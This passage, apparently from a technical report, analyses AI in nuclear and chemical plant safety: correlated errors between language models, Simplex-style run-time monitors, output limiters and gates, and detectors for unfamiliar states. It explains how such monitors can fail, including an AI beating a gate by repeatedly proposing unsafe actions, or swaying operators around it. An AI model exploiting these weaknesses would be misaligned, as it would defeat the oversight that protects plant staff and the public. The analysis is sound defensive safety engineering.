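Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. They considered every program that competent people might write for a given task, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would get input x wrong. θ(x) is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

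The average of θ over all the inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

probability that both fail = p² + the variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs fail independently only in that case.

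Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and a tenth of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs. These are the same figures as in the beta-factor example, although the programs share no equipment and nobody copied any work. Adding a third channel would reduce the rate at which all three fail to one in 100,000 here, but would barely change the result in the beta-factor model.

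In a power plant, the hard inputs are likely to come from rare accidents, failed instruments and combinations of faults, which is also when the crew most needs a second opinion. Two programs that rarely fail together in routine operation may fail together far more often during an accident.

Under the theory, if two design methods tend to produce programs that fail on different inputs, one program from each will fail together less often than two from the same method. Littlewood and Miller, who extended the model, showed that well-chosen differences in method could in principle make joint failures rarer than if the programs failed independently, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes. A designer therefore gains most from a second channel that tends to fail in different situations from the first, even if it is no more accurate overall.

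Testing the finished pair cannot easily show whether the two channels fail independently. To confirm a rate of one double failure in a million demands, engineers would have to run several million realistic demands. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

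### How often AI models make the same mistake

Companies develop AI models separately but draw on much of the same material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

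Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get two independent assessments.

Flawed questions explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models picked the same wrong answer. It attributes such agreement to faults in the test. Seven questions are too few to explain the averages that Kim and colleagues found, though less obvious flaws may have raised those averages.

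Newer studies show how shared errors weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar problem with 17 models, five of them from one family, that answer questions about images. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model's correct answer lost to a wrong majority.

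Comparing models in pairs can also make a larger group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or selection among their answers could have been right on those. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on 2.3% of problems. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

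None of these percentages is a beta factor. A plant designer needs to know how often two models are wrong together, which also depends on how often each is wrong alone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models judging whether statements are true:

probability that both accept a false statement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

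Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts one in 1,000 false statements and ρ is 0.1, the result is again about one in 10,000.

Gorbett and colleagues applied this to 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. The models were wrong so often that about half of the overlap was due to chance, which pairing different families does not reduce.

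Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, chance produces almost none of their double failures, so lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce them by more than a quarter. This assumes the correlation would be the same for rare failures in a plant as for common errors about general facts, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test.

Choosing models by measured behaviour helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. They then picked groups of five whose members differed most. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. That gain is useful for office work but far smaller than the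 hundredfold gap in the shutdown example. All of these studies used general questions rather than plant faults, so they show that independence is a bad assumption but don't provide a number to use instead.

### What AI channels have in common

Two AI products can look separate in a purchasing contract and still share most of what determines their answers.

| Shared item | How it can make both channels fail | What would reduce the overlap |
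|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same event reports, which contain few examples of a rare accident | Different records for each model, or a check that needs no training data |
| Base model | Two products adapted from one language model keep its misconceptions | Base models with separate origins, confirmed from the developers' records |
| Sensors | One faulty transmitter gives both models the same false reading | Separate instruments that measure different quantities |
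| Simulator | Both models learned the errors of the same computer model of the plant | A second simulator built on different assumptions, and data from real plants |
| Supplier | A faulty update or a poor test method affects both products at once | Different suppliers, and updates installed at different times |

Using a different supplier addresses only the last row of the table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks. The NRC's public records are an obvious source of training text for any company serving the nuclear industry, so competing products may well have been trained on them.

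Shared tests can reduce diversity even between models that began with little in common. If developers run both models through the same set of simulated accidents and fix every failure they find, both models' remaining errors will be concentrated in accidents outside that set. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this problem for ordinary programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

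The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of common-cause failure when companies install the same AI at several reactors. An AI adviser that misdiagnoses a fault at one reactor would probably misdiagnose the same fault at all of them.

### Three ways to check an AI adviser

Suppose an AI diagnoses plant faults for the crew, and the designer wants a way to catch its mistakes. Two cases from earlier are useful for testing such a check. In one, a transmitter wrongly shows high pressure. In the other, Three Mile Island, the crew took a high water level in the pressuriser to mean that the core was covered.

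With two models there is no majority, so the designer has to decide what happens when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between the programs disconnected the automatic flap control, and the pilots had backup procedures for flying without it. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. A plant could similarly shut down or hand the decision to the crew.

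If each model fails once in 1,000 cases and both fail together once in 10,000, the second model is worth having because it will expose nine out of ten of the first one's errors. The crew may find the remaining tenth harder to catch than ordinary errors, because both systems will give the same answer. Both trial cases could easily fall into that tenth. Two models that read the same faulty transmitter would both report high pressure. Both could also indicate that the core was covered if they were trained on a simulator that never showed steam forming outside the pressuriser.

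Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that does not require knowing the right answer. Engineers ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "the core is covered" and "the core is not covered". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors. Because the test detects only inconsistency, it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is the kind of mistake the crew at Three Mile Island made.

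A physics-based program is a more promising partner for an AI. It is ordinary software that applies known equations to the measurements, for example by comparing the water entering the system with the water leaving it. At Three Mile Island, a program that compared the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the falling pressure would have shown that the coolant was boiling. Because of the boiling, the pressuriser level did not prove that the core was covered, so the program could have rejected an AI's statement that the core was covered.

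The pairing also makes sense in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. A learned model tends to be weak in situations missing from its training data, while a physics program is weak where its equations leave something out. These weak points probably overlap less than those of two learned models do, although none of the experiments described here measured the overlap.

A program that checks the AI's diagnosis against physics equations can share the AI's errors. If both read the same faulty transmitter, the program may accept a wrong diagnosis, so it needs its own instruments or a comparison of all four pressure channels. If developers trained the AI on data generated by the same equations, any error in the equations will affect both. The program also cannot choose between two physically possible diagnoses, and it has nothing to check if the AI misses a fault and reports nothing.

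The regulators suggest using conventional software more simply, to limit what the AI can output. A program could block any recommendation to reduce emergency cooling unless the plant meets every condition the emergency procedure sets for doing so. The program would not need to judge whether the AI's diagnosis was right. According to Bye, the safety claim may then rest on the traditional system rather than the AI.

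The remaining option is to pair the AI with an operator. An operator who reads the same screen as the AI depends on the same measurements, even though people and neural networks work so differently that no other pairing looks as diverse. If the screen shows only the faulty pressure reading, both will probably be misled. An AI trained to interpret the pressuriser level as the Three Mile Island crew did would have agreed with them.

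Operators can do better when they have other information. The three regulators note that crews normally detect bad readings by comparing channels or checking another instrument. An AI display that replaced four pressure readings with one summary would remove that check. The operator's judgement also stops being independent once the AI's answer is on the screen, because people tend to follow automated advice. To count as a separate channel, the operator would need instrument readings that do not pass through the AI, and ideally would reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

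Sharing an AI adviser can also make people less independent when they check each other's work. A reactor operator and a supervisor who look at different panels may catch each other's mistakes, but if both start from the AI's diagnosis, an error in it can mislead them both.

### What nuclear practice requires

Regulators worried about digital protection systems because redundancy protects less against software faults than against mechanical ones. Pumps with a common weakness often fail at different times, so the crew may discover the problem after the first failure. Identical programs that receive identical inputs fail at the same moment.

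The NRC's reviewers currently use NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which covers common-cause failure due to hidden design defects in digital control and protection systems. It is based on the policy in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. A company that wants to install such a system must assess the whole plant's diversity and layers of defence, in as much depth as the system's importance to risk requires, and analyse each common-cause failure it can postulate. In practice, engineers suppose that the software has failed in every redundant channel at once and work out whether anything else would keep the plant safe. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) sets out a way to find vulnerabilities to such failures.

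If the analysis shows that the plant needs diversity, a common remedy is a diverse actuation system, a backup that starts safety equipment without relying on the main digital system. The IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) covers its design. The US NRC no longer automatically expects this backup. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the NRC's commissioners to let companies use risk calculations to decide how much defence is appropriate, which could mean having no diverse automatic backup. The expanded policy allows risk-informed methods alongside the older approach.

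The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect redundancy, diversity and separation to remain applicable to AI, but they point out that existing standards were not written with AI in mind. For example, the idea of a design defect does not fit AI well. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a failure to a wrong line of code or an error in the requirements. A learned model can give a wrong answer even when its code is correct and its training went as planned, because the situation was unlike its data, and inspecting the design would not reveal that defect.

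The usual categories of diversity in nuclear engineering are design, equipment, function, measured signals, software and the people who do the work, and these can also miss what two AI systems have in common. Two language models from rival companies could count as different software, written by different people and running on different equipment, yet have learned from the same documents. A reviewer applying the principle to AI would also have to ask about training data, base models and simulators.

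The failures to postulate are also harder to list for a language-model adviser. A protection channel has few outputs, so engineers can consider what happens if it fails to trip or trips without cause. A language-model adviser could give the crew any number of plausible wrong explanations. Because the adviser is outside the protection system, a company might never analyze it this way, even though its advice could lead the crew to turn off equipment that the protection system had started.

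The newer risk-informed option is the least suitable for AI because it requires failure probabilities, and according to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Without a value for Q or β, a designer can still use the older method, which is to assume that the AI has failed in the most harmful way its connections and its influence on the crew allow, and show that the rest of the plant can cope.

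## Keeping the plant safe when the AI's reliability cannot be shown

In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote that "no method exists" to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a larger system. This makes it hard to trust the AI with any safety function. They suggested that confidence may have to come instead from the architecture, meaning how engineers arrange the AI and the equipment around it.

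The statement still seems to hold in late 2026. The UK regulator commissioned two reports from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) covers ways of dealing with the uncertainty, and *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sets out assurance research that remains to be done. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international exercise still found it hard to justify AI technically. They also thought an AI's ability to explain itself would not be enough where failure has serious consequences.

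### How many tests it would take

The regulators' statement is too strong if taken literally, since anyone can run a fixed model many times and count its failures. But it is hard to do enough runs and to choose the right ones.

If an AI fails on a proportion p of demands, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5%, passing all n tests supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the true failure rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p.

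| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at ten minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 57 years |

The failure rate in the last row is roughly the one Bye gives for nuclear process control. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests required to about 4.7/p, or 47,000 for a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the developers retrain the model to fix the failure, they must restart the test count because the retrained model is a new one.

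Fast simulators make it more practical to run large numbers of tests. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, trained neural networks to help a simulated pressurised water reactor follow changes in electricity demand. Each simulated 48-hour run took about 20 seconds on a single processor core, so a hundred cores could do about three million such runs in a week.

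The tests must also resemble what the AI will meet in service, in the right proportions. In the same experiment, the networks had to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a limit. They succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs when the demand schedules resembled those in training, but in only 10% to 26% when the schedule changed direction at short notice, which had never happened in training. Thousands more tests with ordinary schedules would not have revealed this weakness. A plant's designers can't list every rare accident or know how often each would occur, so even three million runs without a failure would support a claim only about the situations someone thought to simulate.

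### Limits around the AI

The alternative is to base the safety claim on conventional equipment around the AI. Bye calls this confinement. Engineers can test a controller for its intended use if it has few inputs and outputs, and a backup safety system deals with the consequences if the controller still fails.

Restricting the inputs means giving the AI only the measurements it needs and checking them first. An ordinary program can check that each reading is plausible and that duplicate instruments agree, and disconnect the AI if either check fails. Another program can limit the outputs, for example by capping how far and how fast the AI may move a valve. The separate protection system remains in place, with limits the AI cannot change.

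These layers reduce what engineers have to prove about the AI. Suppose that once a year the AI causes a disturbance that requires a reactor trip, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The protection system would then fail to trip the reactor after such a disturbance about once in 10,000 years. For the AI's part of that claim, engineers need to show only that it causes no more than one such disturbance a year. Three years of representative operation without one would show this at 95% confidence, by the same rule as before. The AI's reliability still matters, since ten disturbances a year would make the risk ten times higher. The calculation assumes that no common-cause failure disables the protection system along with the AI.

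Even with fixed limits on each output, a series of permitted commands can lead to a dangerous state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A useful check therefore has to determine whether the plant could still recover if something else took over at that moment.

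### One switching cycle

Run-time assurance makes this check continuously while the system runs. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller normally runs the plant while a monitor tracks the plant's state. If the monitor detects that the plant is close to a state from which it could not be brought back to safety, a simple, verified controller takes over.

The unverified controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A run-time assurance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

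The same logic could apply to an AI that operates the heaters and spray in a pressuriser. Suppose engineers want the AI to keep the pressure from falling below 2000 psig, which is above the trip limit of 1865 psig. All the figures in this example except the trip limit are invented. With the spray fully open, the pressure falls by 5 psi a second. After the simple controller orders the spray to close, the pressure can fall another 20 psi while the valve moves. The simple controller can therefore hold the 2000 psig limit only if it takes over at 2020 psig or above.

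The monitor checks the plant every two seconds. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, requires it to look ahead two checking intervals, here four seconds. One interval covers the wait until the next check, and the other covers the time the simple controller may take to issue its first command. The check allows for the worst the AI could do during those four seconds.

| Time | Pressure (psig) | Lowest possible four seconds later | What happens |
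|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2043 | 2023 | The AI keeps control, because 2023 is above 2020 |
| 2 seconds | 2033 | 2013 | The monitor switches to the simple controller |
| 4 seconds | 2023 | | The simple controller has ordered the spray to close by now |
| Once the valve has closed | 2003 | | The pressure stops falling and the heaters start to raise it |
| Some minutes later | 2200 | | The monitor may give control back to the AI |

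The switching point is the lowest acceptable pressure, plus the drop during recovery, plus the fastest fall multiplied by the delay:

2000 + 20 + (5 × 4) = 2040 psig

If the monitor looked only two seconds ahead, it would leave the AI in control at 2033, because the pressure could not fall below 2023 before the next check. By the time the simple controller acted, the pressure could have fallen to 2013, and it would then drop below 2000 as the valve closed. Checking every ten seconds would also be safe, but it would raise the switching point to 2120 and leave the AI a much narrower pressure range to work in. Engineers would add a further margin for instrument error.

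Returning control to the AI needs a stricter condition than taking it away, or control would switch back and forth between the AI and the simple controller. In the original Simplex design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it took over, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. *SOTER* returns control only from a smaller region, in which no command could make the system unsafe within two intervals. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time under the simple controller, so that the system settles first. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which a person has to assess the problem before releasing control.

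### What the guarantee depends on

*SOTER* includes a proof that the system stays safe under certain conditions, very few of which concern the AI. Engineers have to show that the simple controller can keep the plant safe starting from any state in which it might take over, and that the monitor and both controllers run often enough. They also need to know the full range of commands the AI could send. An output limiter can keep those commands within the range assumed in the proof. The developers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the proof.

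The proof holds only where the model of the plant is accurate. In the pressure example, the pressure fell by at most 5 psi a second because only the spray was lowering it. If a pipe broke, the pressure could fall faster, and closing the spray would not stop the fall. The simple controller would fail, and the protection system would have to trip the reactor at 1865 psig. Run-time assurance therefore can't replace the protection system.

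For a complicated plant, engineers may not be able to calculate the recoverable region in advance. They can instead simulate the effect of each command the AI proposes before it is carried out. Beja-Battais and colleagues did this with their reactor controllers. A command went ahead if the simulated power balance stayed within its limit for the next 30 minutes. Otherwise, a conventional optimiser, the slower program that the networks had learned to imitate, chose the command.

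| | Ordinary demand schedules | Schedules that reversed at short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limit, network alone | 94% to 97% | 10% to 26% |
| Runs within the limit, with the check and the optimiser | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.5% to 98.7% |
| Share of steps on which the optimiser took over | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The check helped most in unfamiliar conditions, where nobody could have relied on the network alone, but it did not guarantee that the reactor would stay within the limit. The researchers had chosen schedules that the optimiser could complete without breaking the limit, yet the combination broke it in about one run in 70 when schedules reversed. They could not calculate the set of states from which the optimiser could always recover, so an approved command could occasionally leave the reactor in a state where no later command could prevent a breach. The results also come entirely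 from simulation, and the check would be less reliable on a real reactor that behaved differently from the model.

A monitor can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that the AI can operate only in the region where engineers have certified the simple controller. If engineers can certify only a small part of the region that is actually safe, the monitor will often take control from the AI needlessly. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Control room operators might likewise turn off a monitor that kept interrupting a useful AI for no visible reason.

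Some designs avoid abrupt switching with a safety filter, which changes the AI's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to give smoother control and less wear on equipment, but Jäger and colleagues report that filters can instead make commands flicker back and forth. A plant engineer would have to test which effect occurs with the valves being controlled.

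### Where control can go

Instead of switching to the simple controller, the monitor could put the plant in a safe state or hand control to the operator. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that run-time assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not enough. Alerting the operator counts as a backup only if the operator can do the job in the time left.

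| Control goes to | What engineers must show beforehand | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple controller | It can keep the plant within limits from every state in which it may take over | Seconds | It cannot deal with faults its designers left out |
| A safe state | The plant can reach the state and stay there | Seconds to hours, depending on the plant | Production stops, and equipment may suffer |
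| The operator | The crew will notice, understand and act in time | A minute or more, and it varies | Nobody can calculate the delay reliably |

Switching to a simple controller interrupts production least. One may not be available, because companies often turn to AI where ordinary control has failed. But the simple controller does not have to match the AI's efficiency. One that wastes steam but keeps a tank from overflowing is good enough for an hour.

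Moving the plant to a safe state suits cases where the monitor cannot identify the problem, since shutting down may not require a diagnosis. Some plants can reach a safe state more easily than others. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, while an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying and can only circle somewhere safe. A reactor is more like the aeroplane, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling.

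The operator is the only one of the three who might work out a response to something nobody planned for, but operators can act too slowly. In the switching calculation, if an operator needed a minute to notice the alarm and close the spray, the pressure could fall by 300 psi in that time instead of 20. The switching point would then be 2320 psig, above the normal pressure of 2235, so the AI could never be in control.

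Output limits can change that result. If a limiter kept the spray valve nearly closed, the pressure could fall by no more than half a psi per second. The switching point would then be 2032 psi, which allows for a 30 psi drop during a minute's delay and 2 psi for the monitor's four-second look-ahead. A person can reasonably be the fallback for an AI that can move equipment only slowly, but an AI that can move it quickly needs an automatic fallback, with the operator taking over once the plant is stable. If more than one fallback would work in time, designers can choose by comparing the expected loss from each.

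### AI controllers in chemical plants

The longest-running example is a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary controllers had not worked, partly because rain and snow changed the temperature suddenly.

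The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning controller on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. For six months, operators reviewed its suggested valve settings and manually entered those they accepted. In January 2022 the controller began moving the valves itself, and it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of further operation. It now holds the level within 5% of the target and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did.

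Several ordinary measures bounded the AI:

- It controlled two valves on one column, within limits set by fixed rules.
- The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions are met.
- Operators could stop the AI at any time and go back to the normal control system.
- The companies had planned their response to an AI malfunction, according to Yokogawa (2022).

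Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The arrangement resembles Simplex, but it used fixed rules and a manual stop instead of a computed boundary. The operators were the fallback, which was reasonable here because they had done the same job by hand at 15-minute intervals and the automatic shutdown equipment did not depend on them. But the manual stop depended on operators being confident enough to use it, and an operator who feels the need to ask permission may stop the AI too late. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

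Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model, and a member of the plant's staff puts its reliability at 100%. By the 3/p rule, four years without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the AI fails less than about once every 16 months. That is good enough for a column with its own shutdown equipment, but it would be far from enough if the AI were the only thing preventing an accident. Neither company has said how often the rules cut off one of the AI's commands, which would be better evidence of how much the column's safety depends on those rules.

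### Where containment fails

Containment of the AI can fail because the monitor is using a wrong estimate of the plant's state. Giving the monitor separate instruments from the AI's helps, but sometimes the available readings fit two situations that need opposite actions.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on any gate, meaning a program that accepts or rejects an AI's proposed actions:

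α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate permits an unsafe action, and β is the chance that it blocks a useful one. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they can always be told apart. At Three Mile Island, the high level in the pressuriser could have meant that the coolant system was full or that the coolant was boiling. For a gate that read only the level, δ would have been close to zero. If it allowed the crew to cut the emergency injection in 90% of cases when the system was full, it would also have allowed this in about 90% of cases when the coolant was boiling. Better software could not have fixed that, but a gate that also read the falling pressure and the coolant temperature would have had a higher δ.

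Repeated attempts can also defeat a gate. Suppose it accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and the AI keeps proposing new ones until one gets through. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one unsafe action in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen without bad intent, because many planning systems routinely try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues solve this by working out the complete set of safe actions from the state of the plant before considering any proposal. The gate accepts nothing outside that set, so the number of attempts makes no difference.

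Their guarantee also requires that the AI can affect the equipment only through the gate. An AI adviser can also affect it through the operator. If a gate rejects an AI's command to reduce emergency cooling but the recommendation stays on the screen, an operator who believes it can still reduce the cooling by hand. Every action may be within the equipment's limits and the operator's authority.

Engineers can partly close this route by putting the check on the pump's own controls, so that it applies whoever gives the order. This works for the few actions they can identify in advance as dangerous, but not for advice that leads a person to leave something undone. If an AI wrongly attributes a falling water level to a faulty instrument, the crew may spend 20 minutes checking the instrument while the leak continues. The AI has sent no command, so an output limiter has nothing to block and a simple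 controller has nothing to take over. The protection system will still act when the level reaches its limit, but the crew may by then be so convinced of the wrong diagnosis that they turn the safety equipment off.

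## How a model can detect that a situation is beyond its competence

An AI that wrongly attributes a falling water level to a faulty instrument would do less harm if it also warned the crew that it had little basis for the diagnosis. A model that is very good at diagnosing familiar faults may still give no such warning, because that is a separate task. Engineers can add a detector, a separate calculation that estimates whether the model's answer can be trusted.

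### Three reasons for doubt

A model's answer may be unreliable because a sensor is noisy or has failed, because the readings are accurate but fit more than one explanation, or because the plant is out of distribution, meaning in a state unlike those in the model's training data.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or failed sensor | One transmitter shows high pressure and the other three do not | Comparing instruments |
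| Ambiguous situation | A high pressuriser level fits both a full coolant system and a boiling one | Another measurement, such as coolant temperature |
| State unlike the training data | Coolant escapes from the top of the pressuriser, but the model saw only pipe leaks in training | A person, or a method that does not depend on that data |

Many diagnostic models attach a probability to each diagnosis, which helps mainly when more than one known diagnosis is plausible. Suppose such a model has learned four types of leak. It always divides 100% among those four, even if a fifth type occurs, and it may give 98% to the most similar one. The 98% means that this type fits the data better than the other three, but it may still fit badly.

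A detector may not be able to tell the three reasons apart. If a transmitter fails high while the coolant is cooling, the combination of readings will be one that never occurred in training, so a detector for unfamiliar states will flag it even though the cause is a broken instrument. It therefore makes sense to compare the duplicate sensors first.

### Distance from the training data

The most direct way to find unfamiliar states is to measure how far the current readings are from the nearest example in the training data. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, describe a detector of this kind from Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University. They call it LADDR, short for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. For a single measurement, its score can be written as:

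score = 0.2^(d/r)

Here d is the distance to the nearest training example, and r is the distance at which engineers want the score to fall to 0.2. Suppose the nearest example is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is 0.18. A reading of 0.5 scores 1, a reading of 0.58 scores about 0.49, and a reading of 0.68 scores 0.2. With several measurements, each has its own r, and the exponent becomes the square root of the sum of the squared d/r values. The software accepts the model's prediction if the score is above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the tests.

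This method also finds gaps inside the training data, which a check that each reading is between the highest and lowest values in that data would miss. For example, a pressure and a temperature can each be ordinary while the combination is new.

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulated accidents at EBR-II, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In each accident, one of the two main pumps slowed down, reducing the flow through the core. A neural network used the flow and the sodium temperature above the core to estimate the peak temperature inside the fuel, which operators usually cannot measure. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10°C of the simulated value.

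The researchers trained the network on a tenth of the data from 1,024 accidents in which the pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed. They tested LADDR on the rest of that data and on 250 accidents that were more severe, in which the pump slowed to 38.7% of normal speed or less and sometimes stopped.

| | Familiar range of pump failures | More severe failures, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
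| Wrong estimates that LADDR rejected | 4,084 of 4,719 (87%) | 3,487 of 3,887 (90%) |
| Right estimates that LADDR rejected | 931 of 14,756 (6%) | 3,783 of 10,648 (36%) |
| Share of accepted estimates that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |

LADDR caught about nine in ten wrong estimates even in accidents more severe than any in the training data, but it also rejected over a third of the correct estimates in those accidents. Chen and colleagues consider these rejections appropriate because nothing in the training data supported the estimates. However, a plant using the detector would often lose good advice.

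The test was easy in some respects. The researchers had made the network deliberately poor, so about a quarter of its estimates were wrong. LADDR also compared each estimated temperature with those in the training data, which let it catch bad estimates in familiar states. A good network would make fewer errors, and they might be harder to catch. The severe accidents were also worse versions of a familiar fault, and other kinds of fault could behave differently.

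LADDR used only three variables, while Chen and colleagues note that many training sets have ten or more. As the number of variables grows, the same number of examples covers a smaller share of the possible combinations, so a new state may look far from every example even when it is harmless. LADDR also applies only to models without memory, whose outputs do not depend on how the plant reached its present state.

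Engineers can adjust r so that LADDR accepts fewer wrong estimates, but it then rejects more right ones. On the data used for tuning, the setting that accepted no wrong estimates rejected 10.5% of the right ones. When the researchers tuned LADDR to reject no right estimates, 11.6% of the estimates it accepted were wrong.

### Disagreement with other models

Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task, starting each from different random values or giving each a different sample of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers where there are examples, but constrains them little elsewhere. Five networks might estimate the fuel temperature at 600, 601, 602, 603 and 604°C in a familiar state, but at 575, 590, 620, 655 and 710°C in an unfamiliar one. The software raises an alarm when the spread exceeds a limit.

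Wide disagreement among the five networks is good evidence of trouble, because at most one of five very different estimates can be close to the truth. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all five can share an error from their training data or a faulty transmitter.

A physics-based program can also check the AI by comparing their estimates and raising an alarm if they differ by more than instrument error can explain. For example, if the AI predicts a steady water level but the flow meters show 20 kilograms more water leaving each second than entering, either the AI or a meter must be wrong.

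The comparison does not show which one it is, and a leak can distort the result because no meter measures that flow. However, water is conserved even in accidents nobody has imagined, so the calculation can still reveal a contradiction where a learned model has no relevant examples.

### Conformal prediction

The detectors described so far produce a score, and someone has to decide how high or low is acceptable. Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a stated chance of containing the truth. For an estimate of fuel temperature, the steps are:

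1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training and for which the true temperature is known.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable chance that the range misses the truth.
4. Find the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounding up, and call it q.
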